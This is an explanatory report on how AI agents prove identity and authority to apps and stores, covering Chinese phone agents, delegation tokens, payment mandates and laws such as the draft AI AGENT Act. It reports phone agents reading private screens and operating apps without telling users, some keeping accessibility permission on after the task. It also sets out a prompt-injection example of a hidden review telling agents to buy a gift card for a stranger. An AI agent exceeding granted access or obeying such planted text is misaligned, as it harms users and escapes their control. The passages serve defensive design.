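On Android phones, an app that the user has approved as an accessibility service can read the text and controls in other apps, press buttons, type and swipe. Screen readers and apps for people who can't use a touchscreen need these powers, and an AI agent needs little else to order a taxi.

Google's store lets a developer describe an app as an accessibility tool only if its main purpose is to support disabled people. Developers of other apps have to declare why they need Android's accessibility service, explain it to users and obtain their consent. Google has also tightened its policy against apps that use the service to plan and carry out actions autonomously. Since Android 14, an app can hide sensitive parts of its screen from services that haven't declared themselves accessibility tools, so a bank's app can let a screen reader read out a balance while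 hiding the balance from an ordinary assistant.

These store rules have little effect in China, where the government blocks Google's services and phone makers run their own app stores. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, describes a study by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute of six phones with AI agents. The agents used accessibility permissions to read private screen content and operate apps without notifying users, and they could access bank card passwords and chat logs. Some phones turned the permission off after finishing a task, but others turned it on to hail a ride and left it on, which gave the agent much more access than the user had agreed to by asking for a taxi.

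### The Doubao phone and the second consent

China's best-known dispute over phone agents began with ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant, released in preview on ZTE's Nubia M153 on December 1, 2025. The assistant didn't need the accessibility service. Sacks explains that it held a system-level permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which ByteDance could obtain only by working with the manufacturer. It could read the screen and tap on it as if it were the user.

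银杏科技's *当梁汝波带着豆包手机来“敲门”* (2026) found that eight of 23 leading apps soon restricted the phone. Five, including Taobao and Alipay, wouldn't let its owners log in, while WeChat and two others let them log in but blocked the AI from acting. Banks couldn't tell the assistant's taps from the customer's. In January 2026 Pony Ma, chairman of WeChat's owner Tencent, called it extremely unsafe to record people's screens and send the recordings to the cloud. Defenders of the phone suspected that its rivals were protecting their traffic. Both concerns may be genuine, since an assistant that reads everything on a phone is a privacy risk and a threat to any app that sells advertising.

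On the day of the phone's release, a Chinese standards committee published guidelines against agents that imitate users to bypass an app's verification, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*. The guidelines favoured "dual authorization", under which an agent needs consent from both the user and the app, though the committee conceded that a robust system would take time. 杨 (2026), in *授权分野、制度围栏，AI手机走到十字路口*, adds that agents must identify themselves. He reports that on April 30, 2026, the Guangzhou Internet Court issued an interim order in China's first unfair-competition case about an AI agent, and reads the order as judicial support for dual authorization. An interim order is weaker support than a final judgment, and the committee's guidelines aren't legislation.

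Several Chinese lawyers reject dual authorization, which requires an agent to have the app's consent as well as the user's. 冀 (2026), in *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算*, argues that this requirement comes from individual court rulings made before the legislation was complete, and that Chinese data law requires the consent of the person, not of the app that stores her data. He finds it absurd that a user may press a button herself but her agent may not press it for her, and he mentions disabled people who struggle with complex interfaces among those who would lose out. His argument is weaker when an app has blocked agents, because the 2025 competition law he relies on forbids companies to obtain another company's data by evading technical controls. User consent may therefore not excuse an agent that disguises itself to get through. At a Fudan University seminar described in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (宁, 2026),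 most speakers opposed requiring the app's consent for everyday errands but accepted extra checks on payments.

ByteDance tried a compromise in September 2026, when it launched a consumer phone, the NaviX Ultra. Under its Screen Automation Execution Protocol, app developers had 30 days to refuse the assistant access, and could also refuse later. During those 30 days the assistant stayed out of other companies' apps unless they had agreed, so owners of the first phone could no longer use it to hail taxis or order food. *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (闫, 2026) reports that some said they were no longer used to doing these things by hand. The loss would have been far more serious for an owner who couldn't do them by hand.

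After the 30 days, ByteDance planned to treat silence as permission and open the remaining apps gradually. 虎嗅网's *阿宝、小微和豆包* (2026) doubts that silence counts as legal consent. According to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao*, 151 apps had refused by mid-October, 65 of them affiliated with Tencent. Alipay was among the 151, although its own assistant operates merchants' mini-programs by default and reads the screen where a merchant hasn't built an interface for it.

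Developers can set an assistant's permissions by app, page and action. Those settings don't depend on who the user is, so a bank that blocks the assistant also blocks it for blind customers. Dual authorization has the same effect unless someone adds an exception for them.

### Who should be able to use an exception

An exception for disabled users could fail if everyone claimed it. If a store admitted any agent whose user ticked a box marked "disabled", it would soon admit nearly all agents and might then remove the box. Audio CAPTCHAs and Android's accessibility service were made for disabled people but have also attracted others.

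One answer is to base access on the tool, as Android does when it shows sensitive content only to declared accessibility tools. This works for screen readers because few sighted people want them, but it works badly for agents because the blind shopper may want the same agent as everyone else. The accessible control panel that Kodandaram and colleagues built, for example, ran on GPT-5, an ordinary commercial model. If a store accepted only specialist agents, the shopper might have to pay more for a product that has a smaller market and gets fewer improvements.

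The store could instead ask about the person. US rules on Segways let a business ask for "credible assurance" that a customer needs the device because of a disability, but not what the disability is. A disabled parking permit is enough, and so is the customer's word if nothing visible contradicts it. Online, a false claim is easier to make and to repeat many times. A store can reduce that risk by attaching the exception to an established account and keeping its usual purchase limits. Some sighted customers would still lie, so a few more people would use agents to buy ink, but that matters less than letting blind customers finish their orders.

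Allowing exceptions for assistive agents is riskier where every false claim of need damages what the ban protects. Examiners already manage this risk by approving help case by case and limiting it to what the disability prevents. A candidate who can't write may dictate her answers to a scribe, who isn't allowed to improve them. An agent could follow the same rule, reading the questions aloud and typing what she says. In a support group, an agent could likewise read messages to a blind member without storing them for its provider.

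Platforms should also be careful how they enforce a ban, because agents and screen readers often depend on the same information. The agent used in *Morae*'s field study found buttons partly through the labels that programmers add for assistive software. A store that removed or scrambled those labels to confuse agents would make its checkout unusable for blind customers who don't use agents.

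## How an agent can show who it is and whose authority it carries

A store that wants to admit a blind customer's agent and turn away a reseller's bot has to be able to tell them apart. It may want to know up to four things about a visitor:

1. whether it is software;
2. which provider runs it;
3. which user it is acting for;
4. what that user has allowed it to do.

Proof of which account an agent is using, what software it is, or what its user asked for rarely proves the other two. A session cookie identifies only the account, and OpenAI's signature identifies only the software. A signed instruction to buy one ink cartridge shows what the shopper wanted, but the program presenting it might not be the one she gave it to.

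### Impersonation and delegation

Engineers call it impersonation when an agent uses the shopper's login and the store sees only her, even if she asked the agent to do this. In delegation, the store sees the shopper and the agent as separate parties. A provider can therefore be a loyal representative under agency law and still impersonate its user in this technical sense.

South's OpenID Foundation paper recommends replacing impersonation with delegation, largely for accountability. When an agent impersonates the shopper, its mistakes appear in the store's records as hers, and the store can't easily shut out the agent without logging her out too. If the agent has its own identity, the store can cancel its access without affecting her account.

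### A token that names both

The usual way to build delegation on OAuth, the consent procedure that many apps already use, is called an "on-behalf-of" flow. For the ink order it would work roughly like this:

1. On the store's login page, which names the agent, the shopper logs in and agrees to let it read her past orders and place new ones.
2. The store's login server gives the agent a short-lived code. The agent exchanges the code for a token, after proving that it is the program that made the original request.
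3. The agent sends the token with every request. The store checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers what the agent is trying to do.
4. The token expires, unless the shopper or the store cancels it first.

The contents of the token might look like this invented example:

```
{
  "sub": "customer-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "ink-agent-17" },
  "scope": "orders:read orders:create",
  "exp": 1796493600
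}
```

The first field, short for "subject", identifies the shopper, and the second, short for "actor", identifies the agent. The scope lists what the agent may do. The last field gives the time the token expires in seconds since the start of 1970, which here is 6 p.m. UTC on December 5, 2026. The store signs the whole token so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. If the agent were impersonating the shopper, the "act" field would be missing and everything else could be the same.

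This token's scope doesn't allow the agent to change the shopper's password, but the agent could still order a television. To prevent that, the store would have to offer and enforce narrower permissions, such as a spending cap. An ordinary token also works for anyone who copies it. South points to stricter rules, designed for uses such as bank transfers, that tie a token to a secret key held by the program that received it.

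### IDs for agents and signed delegations

An on-behalf-of token is available only where a store has built the login page for it. Two research proposals describe proof of identity and authority that an agent could present to many services.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up that aircraft's incident and maintenance history. Two agents built on the same model can behave differently if an attacker has hijacked one of them, so an investigator needs to know which one placed an order. The ID could also link to safety certificates or name the company that runs the agent.

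Such an ID has to be hard to fake. An attacker could alter it on the way to the store, forge one in a trusted company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption deals with alteration, and digital signatures deal with forgery. Preventing the misuse of a genuine ID requires some way of binding it to what the agent sends. Even a genuine ID doesn't show that the user has permitted anything. Chan and colleagues would include the user's identity only in high-stakes settings.

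South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, added the user's permission. Their design links three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the kind people already use when they sign in to one website with an account from another.
- The agent-ID token describes the agent, including its limitations.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and when its authority ends. It can also show where to check whether she has withdrawn it.

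A store that trusts the user's login service could verify all four facts this way, even if it had never dealt with her provider. She would lose some privacy, because a company whose login service vouches for every errand can learn a good deal about where she shops.

Information about an agent's limitations can matter as much as information about its permissions. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can't process video, so it skips a specialist's recorded assessment and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. Nothing in the login showed that the visitor was an agent, so the portal didn't flag the recording for human review.

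### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth is a more modest proposal for the open web. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google are developing it through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the method. A provider publishes a public key at a web address it controls, and its agent signs requests with the matching private key. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. A signature is more reliable than the label in the user-agent string, which anyone can copy, or an IP address, which a provider may rent from a cloud company.

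A valid signature shows only that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't show that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorized the visit, and the protocol doesn't cover users or delegation. Meunier and Major also advise against tying a key to an individual, because websites could use it to track that person.

When a signature is missing, the website has "learned nothing about the sender", as Meunier and Major put it. An agent can use a signature to prove that it is software, but a store can't conclude that a sender without one is human.

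A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let a provider publish a card stating its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect. The provider writes the card itself, so a website would still have to check whether the agent keeps to it.

### Proof for payments

Card networks and technology companies have concentrated on payment. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as a way to authenticate agents to merchants and a protocol from OpenAI and Stripe as a standard for agent checkout. Mastercard's Agent Pay relies on tokenization, which replaces the card number with a substitute. According to *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026), Agent Pay works only within Mastercard's payment system.

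Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, provides more evidence of what the user wanted. According to South, the shopper first signs an "Intent Mandate", such as an instruction to buy black ink when it costs less than $30. Once the agent finds a cartridge, she signs a "Cart Mandate" for that purchase. If she has authorized the purchase in advance, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself, but only if the purchase meets her conditions exactly. *Provable Authority* adds that the protocol ties each mandate to the contents of the transaction, so nobody can substitute a different product after she has approved the cartridge. Other researchers have proposed single-use mandates, so that an attacker can't present the same one again.

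A mandate authorizes a purchase, but it doesn't oblige the store to give the agent access. A store could accept AP2 at the checkout and still block agents from seeing customers' past orders.

| Evidence | Is it software? | Which provider? | Which user? | What did she allow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | No | No | Her account | No |
| Web Bot Auth signature | Yes, if the provider signs only its agents' requests | The web address that publishes the key | No | No |
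| Agent ID | Yes | If included | If included | No |
| On-behalf-of token | Yes | The agent she approved | Yes | Yes, often in broad terms |
| Signed Cart Mandate | Not by itself | Not by itself | Yes, if tied to her identity | Yes, for one purchase |

### How far the standards had got by late 2026

The IETF's working group adopted the Web Bot Auth draft as its own document on September 1, 2026. That is an early step, and the text can still change. OpenAI already signs its cloud browser's requests in much the same way, so websites can use the method before the standard is finished.

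Standards for permissions are less developed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveyed the field in November. It reports that the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol, which connects agents to each other, standardize only coarse permissions. The finer controls in the survey come mostly from research systems.

In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to software and AI agents, and asked for comments on a possible project. The paper concentrated on agents inside organizations, an easier setting than an online store because an employer already knows its staff and chooses which agents they may use.

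### Why an agent shouldn't get all its user's rights

Ibrahim and Li (2026) distinguish several kinds of delegation in *Overlaying Governance*. In "full delegation", the agent may do anything its user may do, without conditions. They equate this with classical impersonation. Inheritance, taken literally, would also mean full delegation.

The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Suppose a review of the ink cartridge contains text, invisible to people, that tells agents to buy a gift card and send the code to a stranger. An agent with the shopper's full rights might do it. If its token only allows it to reorder things she has bought before, the worst result is an unwanted cartridge. South and colleagues point out that ordinary software enforces such limits, so they hold even if the model follows the hidden instructions. Telling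 the agent not to buy gift cards is much weaker protection, because the model has to interpret and follow that instruction while reading text written to override it.

A con artist can also fool a human assistant, but usually only one at a time, whereas a single malicious review might fool every agent that reads it. Full inheritance is therefore a poor default, even if people are entitled to delegate whatever they like. The shopper may have every right to give an agent access to her whole account, but the agent shouldn't have that access unless she grants it.

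Narrow permissions also cause problems. Zhou and Zhang stress that an agent often discovers what it needs only as it works. If the usual cartridge has been discontinued, the agent may have to look up which others fit the printer, and the shopper may not have thought to allow that. If it asks her about every step, she will soon start approving requests without reading them, which South calls consent fatigue. In one of his examples, an analyst tells an agent to shift an advertising budget towards whatever gets the most clicks, and that one command leads to hundreds of actions within seconds.

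A better arrangement is to set firm limits in advance and have the agent ask only about unusual requests. The shopper could let the agent spend up to $40 on printer supplies and require it to get her approval by phone for anything else. South and colleagues suggest that she could write such a rule in plain language, have a model translate it into precise permissions, and then check the result herself. They favour limits on what an agent can reach, such as particular files or accounts, because these are easier to list than every task it might perform.

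### Permissions that run out

Kim and Kim built a website that gives agents temporary access. A user assigns her agent a high, medium or low level of trust and asks an authorization service for a key. A highly trusted agent can use its key for two hours after first logging in, while one with low trust gets five minutes. An unused key expires after a day if the agent is highly trusted and after six hours if it has low trust. To log in, the agent combines its key with a random number from the website, which proves that it has the key without sending it. The user chooses what each agent may see, and the website blocks access to anything else.

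Expiry limits the damage if the user forgets about an agent. Revocation lets her stop an agent immediately, but it gets harder when the agent passes work to others. Some tokens let an agent create a narrower version for a helper without contacting whoever issued the original. This is quick, and the helper can't gain extra powers. But South warns that if the user then revokes her agent's access, there may be no immediate way to tell every helper. He suggests limiting how many times a token can be used, so that a helper that hasn't been told can't do much with it.

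Delays cause trouble even when nobody is dishonest. If the store's confirmation gets lost, an agent may not know whether its order went through, so it tries again and two cartridges arrive. Each order was within the agent's permission, but the shopper wanted only one. *Provable Authority* proposes setting aside part of the user's spending limit before each transaction and issuing permission that works only once. This would also prevent several agents from spending the same $40 at once.

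### Borrowing an employee's rights

Companies already keep detailed records of which employees may open which documents. Ibrahim and Li propose reusing those rules for AI assistants, with extra limits. An assistant can open a document only if it passes three tests at once:

*assistant's access = what the employee may open ∩ what she has delegated ∩ what the current project covers*

The symbol ∩ means that only documents on all three lists count. Suppose an employee may open 400 documents. She delegates 45 of them to her assistant for an hour, all design documents for the current project, so the assistant can open all 45. If her manager then removes her access to five of them, the assistant can open only 40, and nobody has to edit its permissions. A token with a fixed list might still include the five until it expired. Ibrahim and Li supported their design with formal proofs and speed tests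 on artificial data, though a real company's records would be messier.

Even an assistant that stays within its employee's rights can reveal too much. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent is allowed to see everyone's salary because the officer is, so even without being hijacked, it could disclose the figures to people in the chat who aren't allowed to see them. Limiting its answers to what everyone in the chat is allowed to see would be safer, but South reports that agents have no standard way to do this.

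### Should agents have to identify themselves?

A store that can recognize an agent can honour the customer's choice of it or, as Amazon planned to do with Perplexity's, block it.

Pattison and colleagues would require agents to identify themselves and platforms, in turn, to disclose which agents they block and why. If a store secretly slows down or blocks an agent, the user can't tell whether the agent is performing badly or the store is interfering, so she doesn't know which to replace.

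Requiring only disclosure would favor the store, because the agent gives it the means to exclude the agent, and the user may get nothing in return except an explanation. If stores reject every agent that identifies itself, the user's best chance of getting her ink is an agent that pretends to be Chrome, so the rule would reward the providers that break it. A duty to identify is much easier to defend if stores must also admit agents that comply, unless they have a good reason to refuse. Pattison and colleagues propose both duties, but a legislature or a store could adopt the first without the second. Chan and colleagues are more lenient and would let agents without IDs use services, though perhaps at a slower rate.

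The case for disclosure also depends on the fact in question. People reading a product review have good reason to want to know whether software wrote it. A website needs to know an agent's provider if it wants someone to contact when the agent malfunctions. It has much less claim to the user's name if it wouldn't have asked for it when she visited the site herself.

### Authorized but unnamed

Pattison and colleagues suggest that where a person could have acted anonymously, her agent should by default show that it is authorized without revealing who authorized it. This matters for someone who sends an agent to look up train times or read about an illness. It doesn't affect the ink order, because the store needs a name and address to deliver the cartridge.

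*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), an early draft that has had little security analysis, describes how to build something similar. An organization called an anchor vets and endorses a bot. At a new website, the bot shows that it has an endorsement by using a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that something is true without revealing anything more. The website, or a service working with it, then issues a credential for a limited number of requests. The credential reveals which anchor vetted the bot but not which bot it is, and the website can't use it to link one visit to the next.

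This suits the train times well because the railway can limit each bot's requests without learning who is travelling. But the endorsement shows that an anchor approved the bot, which doesn't prove that a passenger sent it. To prove that, someone who knows the passenger, most likely her provider, would have to vouch for her request. The railway would then have to trust a company that could just as easily vouch for its own scraping.

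A newspaper that offers each reader ten free articles has the harder problem of counting people it can't identify. The draft solves part of it. If a bot uses the same endorsement twice at one website within a set period, the website sees the same code both times and can refuse a second credential. This would limit each reader to ten articles if she had only one endorsement. But a reader with agents from three providers might still get thirty, and Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that a bot can collect several credentials if registration is cheap and the checks are lax.

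If an agent with an anonymous credential posts abuse in a forum, the forum can't use the credential to ban that agent or find out what else it did. The forum could reject everyone the same anchor has endorsed, which would punish many innocent users, or rely on IP addresses, which would weaken the anonymity. For IDs that include a user's identity, Chan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which only government authorities might be able to see it. A forum could then report serious abuse without learning anyone's name, but it would still have no quick way to keep out someone who repeatedly misbehaves.

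Hiding the user's name also doesn't stop a website from excluding agents in general. Under Pattison and colleagues' proposal, the agent still identifies itself, so the railway could block ChatGPT without knowing any passenger's name. Rescorla and Barnes's proposal hides the bot's operator as well, which makes it harder to single out one company. But a website could still turn away every bot, or accept only anchors with demanding rules. For example, they suggest that an anchor might require being a registered corporation, owning a domain name or paying $100. A large provider could meet all three requirements, but someone who runs an agent on her own laptop might have to pay the $100 to check a train.

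## Laws that let people act through a representative

A signed delegation can prove that a shopper authorized her agent, but it doesn't oblige a store to accept the agent. Some banking and privacy laws do require certain companies to accept a customer's representative, and they specify who can act as one. Most of these laws predate AI agents, so it isn't always clear whether a program, or the company behind it, qualifies.

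### Bank data in the United States

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires banks to give a consumer, on request, the information they hold about her account, such as transactions and fees. The Act defines "consumer" to include an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. A representative who asks for her transactions therefore counts as the consumer and in effect inherits her right to them. Software probably doesn't qualify by itself, since under the Restatement only a person can agree to be an agent, but the definition doesn't exclude the software's provider.

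The right is subject to rules made by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which adopted one in October 2024. To qualify, a company had to tell the customer what data it wanted and why, promise to follow the rule's limits, and get her written or electronic signature. It could collect and keep only what it reasonably needed for the service she had requested, which ruled out targeted advertising. Her permission expired after a year unless she renewed it. The bank had to offer a free interface for programs so that she didn't have to give anyone her password.

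An agent could have relied on this rule to check whether the shopper could afford a new printer, but not to make the bank pay for one, because the rule covered information and not transfers.

Banks sued as soon as the Bureau issued the rule in 2024. They argued that Congress had given a right to customers, not to any company whose app a customer had signed up to. In 2025, under new leadership, the Bureau agreed with the banks that the rule was unlawful, then decided to rewrite it. That August it asked the public who could be a "representative", whether the word implied fiduciary duties such as loyalty, and whether banks could charge for access. In October a federal judge in Kentucky barred the Bureau from enforcing the rule until it had finished the rewrite, though customers still had their right under the statute.

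If a representative must owe its customer a fiduciary duty of loyalty, an AI agent provider whose terms disclaim that duty wouldn't qualify, while one that accepted it could. That rule would make sense for customers, but it wouldn't address a bank's complaints about fraud or the cost of running the interface, since even a loyal provider can cause both.

### Licensed go-betweens in Europe

The European Union settled more of this in its second Payment Services Directive (2015). The directive recognizes companies that collect information from a customer's accounts and companies that start payments for her. Both need her consent, and the bank must give them access to her accounts even if it has no contract with them.

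In return, the go-between must accept considerable supervision. A company that starts payments needs a licence, and one that only reads account data needs a lighter registration. Both must carry insurance or a similar guarantee and identify themselves to the bank. A bank may refuse a go-between access only for objective, documented reasons related to unauthorized or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to its regulator.

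Technical rules under the directive also let the go-between's software check a customer's account only four times a day when she isn't actively asking for information, unless the bank agrees to more. The legislators' officials wrote this limit years before anyone had an AI agent, but it directly addresses the problem of software that can run around the clock.

A provider of AI agents can use this system by getting a licence or by working through a company that has one. Its agent still can't do everything the customer can, because she generally has to approve online payments herself with two kinds of proof, such as her phone and a fingerprint. Banks may make exceptions for small sums and for payees she has marked as trusted. The agent can prepare most payments without her, but many will have to wait for her approval.

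If a payment goes out that a customer never authorized, her bank must normally refund her promptly and can then recover the money from the go-between responsible. The go-between must prove that its part of the transaction worked properly. These rules protect her better against a stolen login than against a bad purchase, because a payment she approves is still authorized even if it buys the wrong ink cartridge.

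### Privacy requests in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people ask a business what it knows about them, have the information deleted, and stop the business from selling it. They may make these requests through an "authorized agent", which the state's regulations define as a natural person or a business entity. ChatGPT is neither, but OpenAI could be an authorized agent if a consumer appointed it. Consumer Reports, a non-profit, already acts as one through its app Permission Slip.

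The proof required depends on the request. If an agent asks for a copy of someone's data, the business may demand her signed permission and may also ask her to verify her identity or confirm that she appointed the agent. Signed permission is enough for a request to stop the sale of her data. The stricter check for copies makes sense because an impostor who obtains her file can do her far more harm than one who stops its sale. The agent must keep her information secure and may not use it for its own purposes.

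However, confirmation takes time. Someone who uses an agent to send deletion requests to 200 companies may have to answer 200 emails to confirm them. If she lets the agent answer those too, the companies are again relying on the agent.

California also lets her opt out without appointing anyone. A browser setting called Global Privacy Control adds a short signal to each request, and a business that sells personal data must treat the signal as the user's own instruction to stop. She doesn't have to give her name or prove anything. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including that it had ignored these signals. A law signed in 2025 requires browsers to offer such a setting from January 2027.

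An AI agent could opt a shopper out in two ways, with different results. It could use a browser as a tool, opening a store's page in a remote browser that sends the signal. The opt-out would then apply to that browser, and to the shopper only if the store knows she is using it. Alternatively, the agent's provider could act as her representative under the rules on authorized agents and send a signed request, which would name her from the start.

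| Law | Who may act | Proof | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank-data rule of 2024, blocked in 2025 | A company that accepts the rule's duties | The customer's signed authorization | Information only, for a year at a time |
| EU payment services | A licensed or registered company | Its own identification and the customer's consent | Accounts she chooses and payments she approves |
| California privacy requests | A person or company | Signed permission, sometimes with confirmation | The request she asked for |
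| California opt-out signal | The user's browser | The signal alone | Sale and sharing of her data |

Each of these laws limits what the representative may do, and most require the representative to be someone a regulator can find. The opt-out signal needs no name because a false signal does so little harm. Only the European payment rules set out in detail who pays when something goes wrong, probably because they are the only rules in the table that let a representative move money. A general right to shop through an agent would need similar rules on losses.

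### A right to designate an agent

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed such a right in the AI AGENT Act. His office released a draft for comment on June 29, 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), and he introduced the bill on July 21 as its only sponsor (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Both versions have 25 pages, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the introduced bill as having the same main parts as the draft. Warner therefore seems to have changed little, though the wording may differ.

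The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a draft bill from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, would give each user of a large online platform the right to designate one or more "custodial user agents". Such an agent could manage the user's online interactions, purchases, posts and account settings "on the same terms as a user". The platform would have to maintain an interface for these agents.

This nearly writes inheritance into law, but the details make it delegation. The definition covers only software that the user has expressly authorized in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Section 3(j) bars the agent from having more access than its user. A purchase limit or a closed account would therefore apply to her agent too.

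Amazon could argue that giving an agent access "on the same terms as a user" still leaves the agent restricted, because its users' terms already restrict agents. The draft forbids changes to an interface or its terms that unreasonably deny access, but Amazon's rules on agents came before the bill, so the shopper's provider would have to rely on the broader duty to offer access on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. The provider would probably win, since a right to designate an agent would mean little if a platform's old terms could cancel it.

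### Which platforms and which agents

The duty would apply to a service with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the previous year. Amazon's store would surely qualify. A small shop that sells only ink would not, and neither would most newspapers or university libraries, so the bill would leave many of the disputes over personal licences unresolved.

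The draft doesn't define "customers", so counting them could be difficult for free services. If the word includes people who pay nothing, the right would apply to the largest social networks. The right also covers AI services, so a company such as OpenAI might have to open ChatGPT to a rival's agent on the same principle that would let its own agent into Amazon.

A support group on a large social network would be an awkward case because a member could designate an agent to manage her "online interactions" there, and the draft has no exception for groups whose members speak in confidence. The draft lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, set special terms where privacy or personal safety is at stake, but only in "specific commercial settings", which would hardly include a group for bereaved parents.

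The draft AI AGENT Act would require providers to register with the FTC before their agents used a platform's interface. According to a summary of the draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, registration should keep out malicious apps posing as helpful ones, such as the quiz app that Cambridge Analytica used to collect Facebook data. The FTC could accept a provider's own statement that it complies, which it would then have 180 days to evaluate, or it could leave the evaluation to an independent certification body. A certified provider would be presumed to be meeting its duties, but others could rebut that presumption with evidence.

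The definition of a provider includes a user who runs an agent only for herself, so someone with OpenClaw on her laptop would have to register with a federal agency before it could buy ink through Amazon's new interface. If registration takes five minutes, that is a small burden in exchange for a guaranteed right of access. If the FTC asks her for the security documents it would expect from Meta, she will probably shop without the agent.

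### Loyalty that users can't waive

Section 3(g) lists a custodial user agent's duties to its user. The agent may not benefit itself at her expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against her directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person in the same position. It must also protect her data, keep real-time records of what it does for her, and get her express permission before passing its authority to another company's agent. Providers would have to take reasonable steps to make sure their agents comply.

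These duties resemble those of a human agent. But a human agent's principal can sometimes consent to disloyal conduct, while the draft rules out any waiver by the user, whether by contract or by consent. The draft forbids using the shopper's data for advertising, profiling or sale, so a provider couldn't ask her to let it sell her purchase history in exchange for a cheaper subscription.

The bill is more permissive about commissions than the common law. According to Warner's summary, it would let a provider earn money from affiliate links, which pay the provider when a user buys something, as long as the provider doesn't put the user's interests second. The Restatement forbids such payments unless the principal consents. Under the bill, a provider could take a dollar from an ink maker if it would have recommended the same cartridge anyway, though that could be hard to prove.

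The duties also protect the user much better than the platform. The ban on commercial reuse covers only "user data", which means information linked, or reasonably linkable, to a specific person. A list of ink prices usually isn't user data, so the ban wouldn't stop a provider from copying prices during a customer's visit and selling them to other stores. Amazon would need other grounds to stop this, perhaps in the terms it sets for the interface.

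### When a platform could refuse

Under section 3(f), a platform could turn away an agent if its provider hadn't registered, if it repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity, or if the user had revoked consent. It would be strange to make a platform wait for repeated fraud when the first was serious. But the platform could also set privacy and security standards where reasonably necessary to address a threat, and refuse agents that didn't meet them.

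Suppose Amazon refused Muse because Meta stores customers' passwords. Under the draft, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Amazon files its security standards with the FTC, which publishes them.
2. When Amazon refuses Muse, it reports its reasons to the FTC and explains to Meta which standard Muse failed.
3. Meta has 14 days to fix the problem. Amazon may keep Muse out during that time.
4. If they still disagree, Meta may appeal to the FTC, which can restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or if Amazon's own information doesn't support it.

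Amazon would have to give much better reasons than its own terms now require. It would also have an advantage in a long dispute, because the draft sets no deadline for the appeal and a new provider could run out of money before the FTC decided. The draft puts the 14 days in square brackets, which usually means the number isn't settled.

Platforms could set thresholds for the number and kind of requests and charge for use beyond them. Warner's summary gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. Any fee or limit would have to be reasonably proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and a provider could ask the FTC to review it.

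Amazon might also want to charge for the advertising revenue it loses when agents skip ads. The draft bill doesn't mention this loss, and Amazon would have a hard time including it in a fee, because lost advertising isn't naturally a "cost" of providing access in the way that servers and fraud checks are. The clause limiting fees to that cost is likely to be the most expensive part of the bill for Amazon.

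### A separate door, and nobody to pay

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill is written for agents that enter a platform through a "door" of their own. The bill doesn't address agents that work through the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does. Its definition of a custodial user agent requires the agent to act transparently, so one that hides probably doesn't qualify. The bill would give such an agent no right to enter, but wouldn't expressly forbid it from entering.

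If the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands, Perplexity's customers can keep visiting Amazon through their own browsers without Perplexity committing a computer crime or having to register with anyone. But if the bill passes, Amazon could argue that customers who want an agent can use a registered one, and that it is justified in blocking the others. The bill might therefore make it harder for unregistered agents to operate, even though it doesn't mention them.

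The bill's larger gap is in assigning losses. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected. The bill doesn't settle whether she, the hotel, the platform or the provider should bear the cost, or when an agent can legally bind her. The electronic-transactions statutes would still help determine when she is bound. On who bears the cost, the draft only directs the FTC to set up a working group on fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes by agents, and the group's task is to prevent harm to businesses and the government, not to consumers.

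The FTC could seek penalties from a provider that broke its duties, counting each affected user as a separate violation. That might deter careless providers, but the draft doesn't give the user her own right to sue for the price of the hotel room. The European payment rules are more useful to someone who has lost money, because their first step is a refund.

Congress has paid more attention to agents that attack computers than to agents that book a hotel by mistake, a less serious problem that will probably affect far more users. On September 30, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, used a hearing to promote upcoming legislation that would make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

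### Can anyone check an agent's loyalty?

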